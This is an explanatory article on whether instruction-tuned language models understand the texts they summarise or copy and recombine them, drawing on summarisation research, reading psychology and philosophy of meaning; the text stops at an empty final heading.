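# Do instruction-tuned language models understand what they summarise, or copy and recombine it?

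## How language models and people write summaries

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer to turn a text, the source, into a shorter one that keeps its main information. In the 2020s, large language models have taken over much of this work. These programs learn from enormous amounts of writing to continue a piece of text, and their developers then train them to follow requests such as "summarise this article in three sentences". Their summaries read well, but it is hard to tell from reading them whether a model worked out what the source says or lifted sentences from it and fitted them together. Judging that takes some idea of how models and people produce summaries, since human summaries are the standard most readers have in mind.

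Take a short invented news item as the source:

> The town of Harwick closed its only swimming pool in March, after engineers found cracks in the roof. Repairs would cost £2 million, which the council says it does not have. The swimming club, the diving club and the water polo team have each lost half their members. The school has cancelled its gala, and the lifeguards have found other jobs. On Monday the council's leader said that the pool would not reopen this year.

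### One token at a time

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user pastes in the Harwick item and asks for a summary, the request, the item and whatever the model has written so far all stand in its context, the stretch of text from which it computes its next output. A mechanism called attention weighs the earlier tokens by their relevance to the current position and brings information forward from them. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software picks one, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If $x$ is the request together with the source, and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the summary, then

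$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

This procedure doesn't restrict where the next token comes from. Suppose the summary so far reads "Harwick has closed its only". The token "swimming" continues the source's own phrase, and if the following tokens do the same, the summary is copying. The token "public" would start a rewording, perhaps "public pool". Now suppose the summary begins "Harwick, a market town in". The item never mentions where Harwick is, so the next word can come only from what the network retained from training, or from a guess. Researchers call this retained knowledge parametric memory, because it is stored in the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The same calculation produces copied, reworded and recalled text, and the finished summary doesn't show which is which.

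### How a model learns to summarise

In pretraining, developers train the network to predict each next token in a very large body of text. The penalty for a prediction is $-\log p$, where $p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce this penalty. Predicting well requires grammar, many facts and some sense of how documents usually continue, including documents in which an article appears above its own summary. But a summary is only one way an article might continue. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had pretrained but not yet trained to follow requests. Given an article about a £140,000 handbag and asked for a summary, GPT-3 produced a passable paragraph and then added the question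 "What is the main idea of the article?", much as a school worksheet would. The paragraph also called the bag the most expensive in the world, which contradicts the article.

Instruction tuning trains such a model further to do what a user asks. Developers pair many kinds of requests with good answers and continue training until similar answers become probable. The instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 summarised the handbag article without the stray question or the false superlative. Across ten models, Zhang and colleagues found that this training mattered more than size. The example answers presumably shape the model's style too. If the people who write them stay close to their sources, the model becomes more likely to do the same.

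Developers often also train models on human preferences, which counts here as part of instruction tuning. Raters compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Training then makes answers of the preferred kind more probable, typically with the help of a second network trained to predict the raters' choices. Raters need not write answers themselves, and people do not always prefer what they would have written, so this training could affect how much a model copies. One of the freelance writers whom Zhang and colleagues hired summarised articles mostly in fresh wording, but then preferred a model's far more copied summaries in 57% of comparisons. One writer's choices are weak evidence, but if raters in general have the same preference, this training would push a model towards copying however well it understood the text.

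### When copying was part of the design

A summary is more extractive when more of its wording comes from the source, and more abstractive when more of its wording is new. The terms originally described kinds of system. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes extractive methods as assembling a summary from passages of the source, usually whole sentences, while abstractive methods can produce words and phrases that the source lacks. Summaries written by people differ by degree, so *NEWSROOM* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) sorts journalists' summaries into extractive, mixed and abstractive.

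For most of the field's history, summarisation systems were extractive, meaning that they copied sentences from the source, and the problem was choosing which ones. In *Summarization*, Radev, Hovy and McKeown survey the clues that researchers used, such as a sentence's position, the important words in it, and the number of words or synonyms that connect it to the rest of the text. Crude rules like these do surprisingly well on news, where the main facts come first. See and colleagues found that the first three sentences of an article scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1, a measure of the words that a summary shares with a human-written one, while their own best neural network scored 39.5.

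That network, a pointer-generator, could both copy and write. It was of an older, recurrent type, which reads a text word by word. At each step it computed one set of probabilities over a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 words and another over the words of the source, and a switch $g$, somewhere between 0 and 1, blended them:

$$P(w)=g\,V(w)+(1-g)\,C(w).$$

Here $V(w)$ is the probability of the word $w$ under the fixed vocabulary, and $C(w)$ is the share of attention that falls on the places where $w$ occurs in the source. One test article was about Muhammadu Buhari, the newly elected president of Nigeria. His name was not in the vocabulary, so $V(w)$ was zero. If the switch stood at 0.3 and 80% of the attention fell on "Buhari", the name would get a probability of $0.7\times 0.8=0.56$. A similar network without the pointer could only print a placeholder for an unknown word. The switch also helps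 researchers study copying, because they can read its value at each word. *To Point or Not to Point* (2021), a study of how such a model paraphrases, centres on the switch.

An instruction-tuned transformer usually has no separate switch for choosing between copying a word and generating a new one. Its vocabulary includes pieces small enough to spell any name, and it produces copied and new words by the same mechanism. Some attention heads learn to copy, although engineers did not design them to do so.

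None of this settles whether a summary is faithful, meaning that the source supports everything it states. Even a copied summary can be unfaithful. The pointer-generator wrote that Buhari planned to "aggressively fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". In the article, corruption has plagued Nigeria as a whole, and Buhari wants to curb violence in the northeast. See and colleagues label this output accurate but repetitive. The error is easy to miss because the model spliced together phrases that do appear in the article. A true statement can also be unfaithful. If Harwick had been a real town, a model might have correctly added the name of its council leader from parametric memory, but the item would still not have supported the name.

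### What readers do with a text

Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, set out an account of how people get from a text to its gist. A reader, on this account, represents the text as propositions, units of meaning that each consist of a predicate and the things it applies to. The start of the Harwick item would be roughly (CLOSE, TOWN, POOL). The propositions and the links between them make up the microstructure of the text. Three rules reduce it to a macrostructure, which is the gist:

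- **Deletion** drops a proposition that no later one needs for its interpretation. The month of the closure can go. The pool cannot, because too much of what follows refers back to it.
- **Generalisation** replaces several propositions with one about the class to which they belong. The swimming club, the diving club and the water polo team become "the town's water sports clubs".
- **Construction** replaces several propositions with a single larger fact, of which they are normal conditions, components or consequences. The lost members, the cancelled gala and the departed lifeguards become "organised swimming in Harwick has collapsed".

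A reader can reapply the rules to each summary they produce until little more than a title remains. What they keep depends on their purpose. A local taxpayer, for example, would keep the £2 million but might drop the clubs. The formal version of the rules requires the text to imply the gist, which is close to requiring a faithful summary. But construction also needs knowledge from outside the text, since a reader must already know that galas and lifeguards are part of organised swimming. People therefore draw on memory when they summarise, as machines do, and would struggle to summarise anything without it.

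The account does not cover wording. Kintsch and van Dijk had students at the University of Colorado summarise a 1,300-word research report in 60 to 80 words, and they counted a statement as a "reproduction" if its meaning matched a proposition of the text or of its gist, even if the words differed. Once readers have the gist, whether to use the author's words or their own is a separate and largely stylistic choice.

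Even so, a summary's wording does give some information about the writer's skill. Brown and Day (1983), in *Macrorules for Summarizing Texts*, adapted the rules and tested who could use them. They rewrote two passages from school geography books, each about 500 words long, to include trivia, repetitions, lists with an obvious category name, and paragraphs with and without a topic sentence. They then asked 67 American schoolchildren and university students to summarise them. Every group, from fifth graders aged ten or eleven to first-year students at the University of Illinois, left out between 82% and 98% of the trivial or redundant material. Inventing a topic sentence where the passage had none was far harder. The fifth graders did it on 14% of the occasions that called for it, and the university students on about half.

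The younger children mostly followed what Brown and Day call the copy-delete strategy. They went through the text in order, decided whether to keep each element, and copied what they kept more or less verbatim. Summarised this way, the Harwick item reads: "The town of Harwick closed its only swimming pool in March. Repairs would cost £2 million. The school has cancelled its gala." The result is recognisably a summary, and Brown and Day suspect that children keep using the method because teachers accept what it produces.

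Brown and Day also recruited two experts, graduate students who taught college writing. The experts invented topic sentences 84% of the time, against 49% for the university students. They tended to settle the topic sentences first and build the summary around them, and they merged paragraphs on a common theme. Two people, chosen partly because they summarised well, are weak evidence about experts in general, though the trend with age among the other 67 participants is in the same direction.

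However, copying a paragraph's topic sentence became more common with skill. Both fifth graders and university students copied, but the university students were much better at choosing the important sentence. One of the rules Brown and Day scored was to use a paragraph's topic sentence almost verbatim if it had one. In summaries of free length, use of this rule rose from 29% among the fifth graders to 72% among the university students.

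### Cutting and pasting by professionals

Professional summarisers reuse a great deal of text. Jing and McKeown, in *Cut and Paste Based Text Summarization*, compared 30 news, medical and legal articles with the summaries that professionals had written of them, and found reuse of the article's text "almost universal". They distinguish six operations by which a sentence of the source becomes a sentence of the summary. With the Harwick item they work like this:

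| Operation | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence reduction | Cuts phrases out of a sentence | "The town of Harwick closed its only swimming pool." |
| Sentence combination | Merges material from several sentences | "The town of Harwick closed its only swimming pool in March, and repairs would cost £2 million." |
| Syntactic transformation | Changes the grammatical structure | "Engineers found cracks in the roof, and the town of Harwick then closed its only swimming pool." |
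| Lexical paraphrase | Swaps a phrase for an equivalent | "Repairs would cost £2 million, which the council says it cannot afford." |
| Generalisation or specification | Makes a description broader or more exact | Broader: "The town's water sports clubs have each lost half their members." More exact: "Harwick's only swimming pool" in place of "the pool". |
| Reordering | Moves a sentence | The leader's statement that the pool would not reopen comes first. |

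Specification needs some care because the exact detail may not be in the item. "Harwick's only swimming pool" comes from the item's first sentence. But the item doesn't name the council's leader, so a writer who replaced "the council's leader" with a name would have to take it from another source, remember it or invent it.

The operations describe how a summary relates to its source. Jing and McKeown explicitly do not claim that people follow these steps when they write, and a sentence that looks like a result of reduction may have been written another way.

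In *Using Hidden Markov Modeling to Decompose Human-Written Summaries*, Jing (2002) measured how often professional summary writers cut and paste. Jing wrote a program that traces each word of a summary sentence to its most likely position in the article, assuming that neighbouring words usually come from neighbouring places. A sentence counted as cut and paste if borrowed phrases made up more than half of its words. By this count, 81% of the 1,642 sentences in 300 summaries of telecommunications news were cut and paste. Of all the sentences, 42% drew on a single sentence of the article and 39% on two or more, while the writers composed the remaining 19% from scratch.

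The 81% is probably a little high. A human judge checked the program's results for 305 sentences and found about 6% wrong, mostly because a newly written sentence happened to share many words with the article. All 300 summaries came from one organisation, and publications differ in how they write summaries. Grusky and colleagues collected 1.3 million summaries from 38 news publishers. These ranged from long copied passages to mostly new wording, and BuzzFeed's were closer to mostly new wording.

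Despite such figures, professional summarisers presumably understand what they read, so the amount of reuse cannot show, on its own, that the writer of a summary failed to understand the source. Jing and McKeown cite a 1998 study in which professional abstractors kept as close to the author as they could because their role required them to avoid inventing anything. The attorneys who summarise court rulings for Westlaw also reuse long stretches of the court's language, as an example in Jing illustrates, presumably because changing a word might change the law as stated. Deciding which sentence to keep, and what can be cut from it without changing its meaning, may take as much understanding as writing a new one, although a ten-year-old who works by copy-delete can reuse just as much wording.

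## What copying, recombining and understanding would each predict

People who understand a text may still copy from it, so copying and understanding are not mutually exclusive. It is more useful to ask how a model produced a particular summary. The several ways it could have done so predict different results when someone rewords the source, changes a fact in it or removes it.

### Four explanations

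Four explanations cover most of what people mean by copying, recombining and understanding. Each is paired here with a summary of the Harwick item that a model might write if that explanation were true.

- **Copying.** The model picks out stretches of the source and splices them together. "The town of Harwick closed its only swimming pool in March. Repairs would cost £2 million."
- **Rewording.** The model puts one sentence after another into different words, without connecting them. "Harwick shut its sole pool in March because of a damaged roof. Fixing it would take £2 million. Three clubs are down to half their former size." The enterprise architect Gerben Wierda's charge that ChatGPT shortens texts and does not summarise them is close to this.
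- **Recall.** The model writes what it retained from training, or guesses what a text of this kind usually contains. "Harwick's ageing pool has closed after budget cuts, to the dismay of residents." Nobody in the item expresses dismay and the pool closed because of its roof, but stories about closed pools often feature angry residents and budget cuts.
- **Comprehension.** The model forms a representation of what the whole text says and writes from that. "Harwick cannot afford to repair its only pool, and organised swimming in the town has fallen apart as a result." No sentence of the item states that the closure drove the clubs' members away, so a reader has to make the connection.

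From here on, comprehension means having a representation of what a text says that persists when the text is reworded and guides selection, inference and answers about the text. A stored copy of the words doesn't meet this definition, because it changes whenever the words do. Information in a network that doesn't affect what the network writes doesn't meet it either. The definition doesn't require consciousness, and it allows for degrees, since a reader can follow who did what in a story but miss why. Comprehension also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because someone can understand an article well and still get a figure wrong.

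"Recombining" could mean rearranging pieces of the source or pieces of the training data. The phrase "stochastic parrots", which the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues applied to language models in 2021, refers to recombining training data. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* describes an argument against that description by the computer scientists Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal. Suppose that making sense of texts takes 1,000 skills, such as detecting irony or following the word "because". There are about 41 billion ways to choose four of them, so if a model can combine any four, most of those combinations cannot have appeared in its training data. In a test of this kind, GPT-4 combined six skills 10% to 15% of the time. That is decent evidence against mere repetition of training text, but it has little bearing on summaries. As Arora points out, the work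 concerns originality, not accuracy, and a summary can be original but wrong about its source.

One summary may well mix the four. A model might copy the opening, reword the sentence about money and guess at the residents' reaction. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review research on how these models work internally and conclude that sophisticated and crude mechanisms coexist inside a single model. They prefer to ask which mechanisms carry out a given task rather than how to classify language models as a whole. This suggests judging a summary one statement at a time.

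### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Copying | Rewording | Recall | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the copied wording | Long runs of words shared with the source | Few long runs, but each summary sentence matches a source sentence | Little overlap, unless the model memorised the text | Any amount |
| Reword the source but keep its content | The new wording turns up in the summary, and the choice of content may shift | Similar content, if each sentence keeps its meaning | Little change | The same main points |
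| Change one fact | The new fact appears only if the copied stretch contains it | The new fact appears, but statements that depend on it stay as they were | The original or more usual fact tends to remain | The new fact appears if it matters, and its consequences change too |
| Withhold the source and leave only its title | Nothing to summarise | Nothing to summarise | Much of the summary survives | Details found only in the source disappear |
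| Ask questions about the whole text | Right when one passage holds the answer | Right when one passage holds the answer | Right for famous texts and typical events | Right even when the answer depends on several passages |

Changing a fact is a better test when other parts of the text depend on it. Suppose the item reported that a local businessman had offered to pay the £2 million. A model that rewords would add the offer to its sentence about costs. A model that understood the item would also stop writing that Harwick cannot afford the repair, and might lead with the possible reopening. A model that relied on recall might still attribute the closure to budget cuts.

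Improbable changes are especially informative because models tend to produce probable text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Newer models that reason before answering do much better, though the probability of the answer still affects them.

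Results from withholding the source are easier to misread. If a model can summarise a famous novel from its title alone, it could have relied on memory when given the text, but that doesn't show that it ignored the text. Poor recall doesn't necessarily mean poor reading either. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to work out "B is A", but *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that they have no difficulty reversing the relation when the facts are in the prompt, as the source is when a model summarises it.

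Questions about the whole text also need care, because a model can answer many of them by finding one sentence, and *Attention Flows* (2026) argues that retrieval is not comprehension. "How much would repairs cost?" tests only retrieval, whereas "Could the diving club practise in the town's pool in May?" requires a reader to combine the closure in March with the leader's statement on Monday. Some models can make this kind of inference well. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested whether models keep track of people and objects in stories, including states that a reader must infer because the text never mentions them. Both humans and models became less accurate as situations grew more complicated, but large enough models were more accurate than the humans. Comprehension is therefore a serious candidate explanation, at least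 for this part of reading.

### An expert's quotation, a thesaurus and a translation

A specialist who has read a long paper might summarise it for a colleague by quoting its best sentence word for word. A crude program that prints whichever sentence contains the paper's most common words might print the same one. The two summaries would be identical, so no analysis of their text could distinguish the specialist from the program. The difference would appear only if the colleague altered the paper or asked why the sentence mattered. The table therefore allows any amount of copying under comprehension.

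New wording is weak evidence of comprehension, because a program can produce it by swapping words for synonyms. Such a program might turn the start of the Harwick item into "The municipality of Harwick shut its sole swimming pond in March, after technicians discovered fissures in the ceiling". Hardly any phrase survives, but the program has no representation of what happened in Harwick. It might also choose a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, and change "diving club" to "diving cudgel". A better program would use the neighbouring words to choose the right sense of "club". That requires some representation of what a sentence says, but not of how the sentences relate to one another.

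A model can't copy a summary in another language from an English source, except for names and figures. "Harwick hat kein Geld, um sein einziges Schwimmbad zu reparieren", German for "Harwick has no money to repair its only swimming pool", shares only the town's name with the English item. But the model could still be rewording, because translating one sentence after another would produce just as little overlap.

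Still, the ability to move between languages suggests that a model has internal representations that do not depend on particular words, and researchers have found examples. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "feature", a direction in a network's internal activity, in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across different descriptions, in several languages and in pictures, and was most active only when the bridge was present. When researchers amplified the feature, it changed what the model wrote: its replies returned to the bridge whatever the topic. This meets part of the definition of comprehension, but only for a single landmark. To understand the Harwick item, a model would also need to represent how the closure, the money and the clubs relate.

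### Whether form alone can yield meaning

Some critics would not accept success on all these tests as understanding. The best-known argument comes from Bender and Koller in 2020, who make it with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It gets through small talk, but when the other islander wants help fending off a bear, it fails, because it has never had access to the things the words refer to. The argument has roughly three premises:

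1. Meaning connects linguistic form, such as strings of letters, to something outside language.
2. A language model learns from form alone.
3. No learner can work out that connection from form alone.

If all three are true, a language model cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that meaning does not require a connection to the world, because a concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts. Nobody can point to "justice" or "prime number", but the relations that define them are plentiful in text. On this view, we can't tell whether a model has meanings from its training objective and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

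*Agentic Large Language Models* gives other replies. Someone who has never seen the Andromeda galaxy can refer to it because they belong to a community with a history of using the name, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models may inherit reference from the same community through its writings. If so, form is more connected to the world than the premise about learning from form alone implies. There is also some evidence that text carries the structure of things outside it. When Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a grid world made of text, it applied unseen direction words correctly, even after they rotated the world. It failed when they scrambled which words went with which directions, which suggests that it was using a learned structure and not just fitting arbitrary labels.

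The premise that models learn from form alone is also less accurate than it was in 2020. Many models now process images, and some take actions. A model that deletes a file and then fails to open it, for example, gets a kind of feedback on the word "delete". But most of that feedback still arrives as text, and *Agentic Large Language Models* reports no known test of whether taking actions changes a model's representations.

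For summaries, the main limitation of Bender and Koller's argument is that it doesn't distinguish between the four explanations. If the argument is sound, a model that copies sentences and a model that works out why the clubs lost their members both lack meaning, but only the second would produce a useful summary.

### Context and co-text

Durt's *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding and Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It uses "co-text" for the text surrounding a word and "context" for everything that gives the word its sense, including the co-text, the situation, the writer's purpose and the reader's life. Language models calculate relations within co-text, whereas human readers place a text in this wider context.

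The computer scientist Christopher Manning gives the example of someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. That person has some grasp of the word through its connections with India and wind instruments. Manning concludes that language models, which learn vast networks of such connections, learn meanings too. Durt replies that the explanation works for a person only because they already understand words like "Indian" and "oboe", having learned language in a world that was meaningful to them before they could speak. Without that understanding, the definition would be like a Chinese dictionary to someone who knows no Chinese. Durt thinks adding cameras or motors would not help, because their signals would just be more co-text to the model.

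That last step is the hardest to accept, because nerve signals are also just signals until a brain does something with them. If a machine's use of its cameras can never count as contact with the world, it isn't clear what could. Durt would presumably point to the shared life that surrounds human perception, but then the claim is no longer about computation but about ways of living.

Durt does not call models parrots, though. Patterns of word use come from people who were using words in real situations, so recombining those patterns can make up for much missing context. One can test how much. Summarising looks like a favourable case because the prompt contains the source, which is co-text, but the prompt may not contain the reader's purpose.

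### Counting abilities and internal structure

Functional accounts of understanding look at what a system can do and how it does it, rather than what it is made of. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) distinguish ability-based accounts, on which understanding consists in performance, from model-based accounts, on which it consists in having the right internal structure. They compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a list of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION calculates $d=\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who equates understanding with the test score would prefer LOOK-UP, while someone with a model-based account would prefer EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time. An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION, but only if the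 test includes times missing from the list.

The reason for altering sources is that a model which had memorised an article and its published summary would resemble LOOK-UP, and would do well until someone changed the article. The working sense of comprehension combines the two kinds of account, because it requires both a representation and successful use of it. Freeborn (2026) proposes a similar standard in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, which is having an adequate internal model that is stably connected to its target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks current systems often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also accepts that models have substantial functional understanding in limited domains, and treats both "they think like humans" and "they understand nothing"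 as errors.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports van Rooij and Guest's view that AI systems are "decoys" that may lead researchers to mistake success on particular tasks for human-like cognition. The warning applies to summaries too, because people would infer understanding from a fluent summary if another person had written it.

### Whether tests for people work on models

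Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give that worry a precise form. Teachers can test a student with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same manner, and one good question will expose the mistake. Let an interpretation $f$ mark each possible example or definition of a concept as valid or invalid, let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation, and let $F_h$ be all the interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

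$$f\in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

No person can pass such a test and still have the concept wrong. But a model's interpretation might not be in $F_h$, in which case the model could answer everything in $S$ correctly and fail elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. They conclude that tests designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand in the ways that people do. This is slightly too strong, because a test could still catch some misunderstandings that people never have. Its validity for models depends on how often it misses them.

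Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still erred on about 28% of the questions that asked it to recognise examples. Guessing would get half of those questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 equal to chance, which gave a "potemkin rate" of 0.55. The potemkin rate was 0.40 for producing examples and 0.40 for editing them. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

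A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, fairly objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the experiment had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that no competent person would make, but without a human error rate it is hard to tell how much of the 28% is peculiar to models. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by now, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. More generally, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against overlooking incidental obstacles that hide a model's competence, and against dismissing a method because it is not the human one. Tokens, which represent spelling better than sound, could be such an obstacle when a model fails to rhyme.

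These objections weaken the numbers more than the reasoning. When a colleague writes an accurate summary of an article, we can safely assume they could answer simple questions about it, so for people the summary is nearly a keystone, a test that only someone who understands the article would pass. For a model, that assumption needs checking. If a model writes that Harwick has lost its only pool and then states that the diving club can practise there in May, the summary was a potemkin, a correct answer given without the understanding it would imply in a person.

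### What the tests can settle

Suppose a model passed every test in the table, and researchers found a representation of the Harwick story inside it and showed that editing this representation changed the model's answers. Beckmann and Queloz would presumably say that the model understood the story. Durt would say that it had compensated remarkably well for missing context. They could agree about everything the model did, and no further experiment on the Harwick item would settle their disagreement. Whether understanding requires the right history of contact with the world is a question about what the word should mean, as *Agentic Large Language Models* partly acknowledges. Some philosophers also require conscious experience, which has no widely accepted measure, as Chen and colleagues note.

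The tests can settle narrower questions: whether a statement came from the source or from recall, whether the main points survive a rewording, and whether changing a fact changes the statements that depend on it. Behaviour alone cannot rule out every other explanation, because memorisation and shallow cues can also produce a right answer. Researchers can go further and decode what a network represents, but a network may contain information that it never uses. The strongest evidence comes from changing the representation and seeing whether the output changes too. That requires access to a model's parameters, so most such experiments involve small models and narrow tasks.

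## Measuring how much wording is copied

Measuring copied wording needs only the source and the summary, so it makes sense to do it first. A program counts how many of the summary's words also occur in the source and checks whether they come in long runs or one at a time.

### Coverage, density and novel n-grams

Researchers mostly use two measures that Grusky and colleagues introduced to compare the styles of news publishers. Their program starts at the first word of the summary and finds the longest run of words beginning there that also occurs in the source. It marks that run, which can be a single word, as a fragment and continues from the word after it. If a word doesn't occur in the source, the program treats it as new and moves to the next one.

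Let $|S|$ be the number of words in the summary, $F$ its fragments and $|f|$ the number of words in a fragment $f$. Then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f\in F}|f|,\qquad \text{density}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f\in F}|f|^2.$$

Suppose a ten-word summary contains a copied fragment of three words, another of four words, and three new words. Its coverage is $(3+4)/10=0.7$, and its density is $(9+16)/10=2.5$. The lengths are squared because density averages, over every word in the summary, the length of the fragment that word belongs to. Three words score 3, four score 4, and the three new words score zero, which gives $(3\times3+4\times4+3\times0)/10$. Dividing density by coverage gives the average for the copied words alone, which is about 3.6.

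Coverage should be reported with density because a writer can rearrange a source's words to state something new. "The council cancelled the gala" has a coverage of 1 because every word occurs in the Harwick item, but in that item the school cancelled the gala. The density is only 1.4 because the longest fragment is the two-word "the council".

Other studies count novel n-grams, the runs of $n$ words in a summary that do not occur in the source. For single words, the novel share is one minus the coverage. For longer runs, even light editing raises the share quickly. Replacing every third word of a copied sentence would make every three-word run new, although two thirds of the words would still come from the source.

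These are the scores of the four invented Harwick summaries that illustrated copying, rewording, recall and comprehension, ignoring punctuation and capital letters:

| Summary | Coverage | Density | Novel three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1.00 | 9.13 | 0% |
| Rewording | 0.48 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Recall | 0.46 | 0.46 | 100% |
| Comprehension | 0.50 | 0.70 | 100% |

Coverage clearly distinguishes the copied summary from the other three, but it barely distinguishes those three from each other. The recall summary contains two made-up details, the budget cuts and the residents' dismay, yet its coverage is only 0.04 below that of the summary that includes an inference about what happened to the town's swimmers. Much of the overlap consists of words like "the", "of", "in" and "has", which appear in nearly any English text.

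### A model that learned to copy

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives clear evidence that training can teach a model to copy. The OpenAI team trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using labellers' choices of the best of four candidate summaries. After 60,000 of these comparisons, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, although it had no pointer or other built-in mechanism for copying.

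The labellers' instructions partly explain this. They said to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying, and a sentence copied whole from an article is usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each collection and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries stated only what the source supported. For a version of GPT-2 trained instead to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. That version reworded more, but it often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together.

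The labellers may also have judged summaries by whether they copied the source, since it is much quicker to see that a sentence appears in an article than to check a paraphrase. That would explain why they preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. It would also explain why they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summary, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

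The model varied what it copied. On Reddit, 28% of its summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with something like "hi" or "okay". This looks like a sensible choice of content. GPT-2 already skipped such openings before the preference training, though, so the labellers may not have taught it anything about selection.

The same preference training had a much weaker effect on a model that had first learned to imitate human summaries. That model copied whole sentences 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. Its summaries were also accurate less often, so its lower rate of copying can hardly mean that it understood more.

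### What instruction tuning changed

Zhang and colleagues based their finding that instruction tuning matters more than size on human ratings of summaries, including those of GPT-3 in three sizes with and without tuning. Three people rated each summary for faithfulness, yes or no, and for coherence and relevance on a scale from 1 to 5. These are some of the average ratings on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail:

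| Version of GPT-3 | Example summaries in the prompt | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion parameters, untuned | None | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| 350 million parameters, tuned | None | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| 175 billion parameters, tuned | None | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| 175 billion parameters, untuned | Five | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| 350 million parameters, tuned | Five | 0.84 | 3.84 | 4.07 |

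Without examples in the prompt, the small tuned model beat an untuned model 500 times its size on all three ratings. (Zhang and colleagues inferred the sizes of the tuned models from their product names.) It would be surprising if such a small model understood news better. Without examples, the large model often ignored the request and wrote something irrelevant. Adding five example summaries to the prompt was enough to bring it slightly above the small tuned model in coherence and relevance, and well above it in faithfulness. Examples in a prompt do not change a model's parameters, so the large model must already have been able to summarise. Tuning seems to have made models do the task when asked, and these ratings give little reason to think that it also improved their understanding.

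The small model's success also raises doubts about the ratings. A summary made of an article's opening sentences would probably seem coherent and relevant, and Ziegler's labellers liked such summaries. Zhang and colleagues measured copying only in the largest tuned model, so we don't know whether the small one got its ratings by copying opening sentences.

Zhang and colleagues compared models with six freelance writers, whom they hired because readers had rated the summaries that came with the news articles below those of most models. The writers summarised 100 articles in about 50 words each and were not told to use their own words. The largest tuned model tended to exceed any word limit, so the researchers asked it for 25 words and got about 50. Its summaries had a coverage of 0.92 and a density of 12.1, compared with 0.81 and 2.07 for the writers' summaries. Dividing density by coverage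 suggests that a copied word belonged to a run of roughly 13 words in the model's summaries and between two and three in the writers'.

The researchers then classified the editing in ten randomly chosen pairs of summaries, using Jing and McKeown's operations plus one for copying a whole sentence. Both the model and the writers often combined sentences, but the writers swapped phrases and generalised much more than the model did. The model sometimes copied an entire sentence, which the writers never did. Ten pairs are too few for reliable percentages, but the pattern fits the difference in density.

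Six people compared 100 pairs of summaries and overall preferred the writers', with their fresher wording, about as often as the model's. Agreement between readers was barely above chance (0.07 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), although each reader's own preference was fairly stable. Readers judged the writers' summaries more informative only 51.1% of the time, although Zhang and colleagues had expected writers who condense in their own words to fit in more information. At least on short news articles, a sixfold difference in density had no clear effect on how useful people found a summary.

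### Newer models copy less

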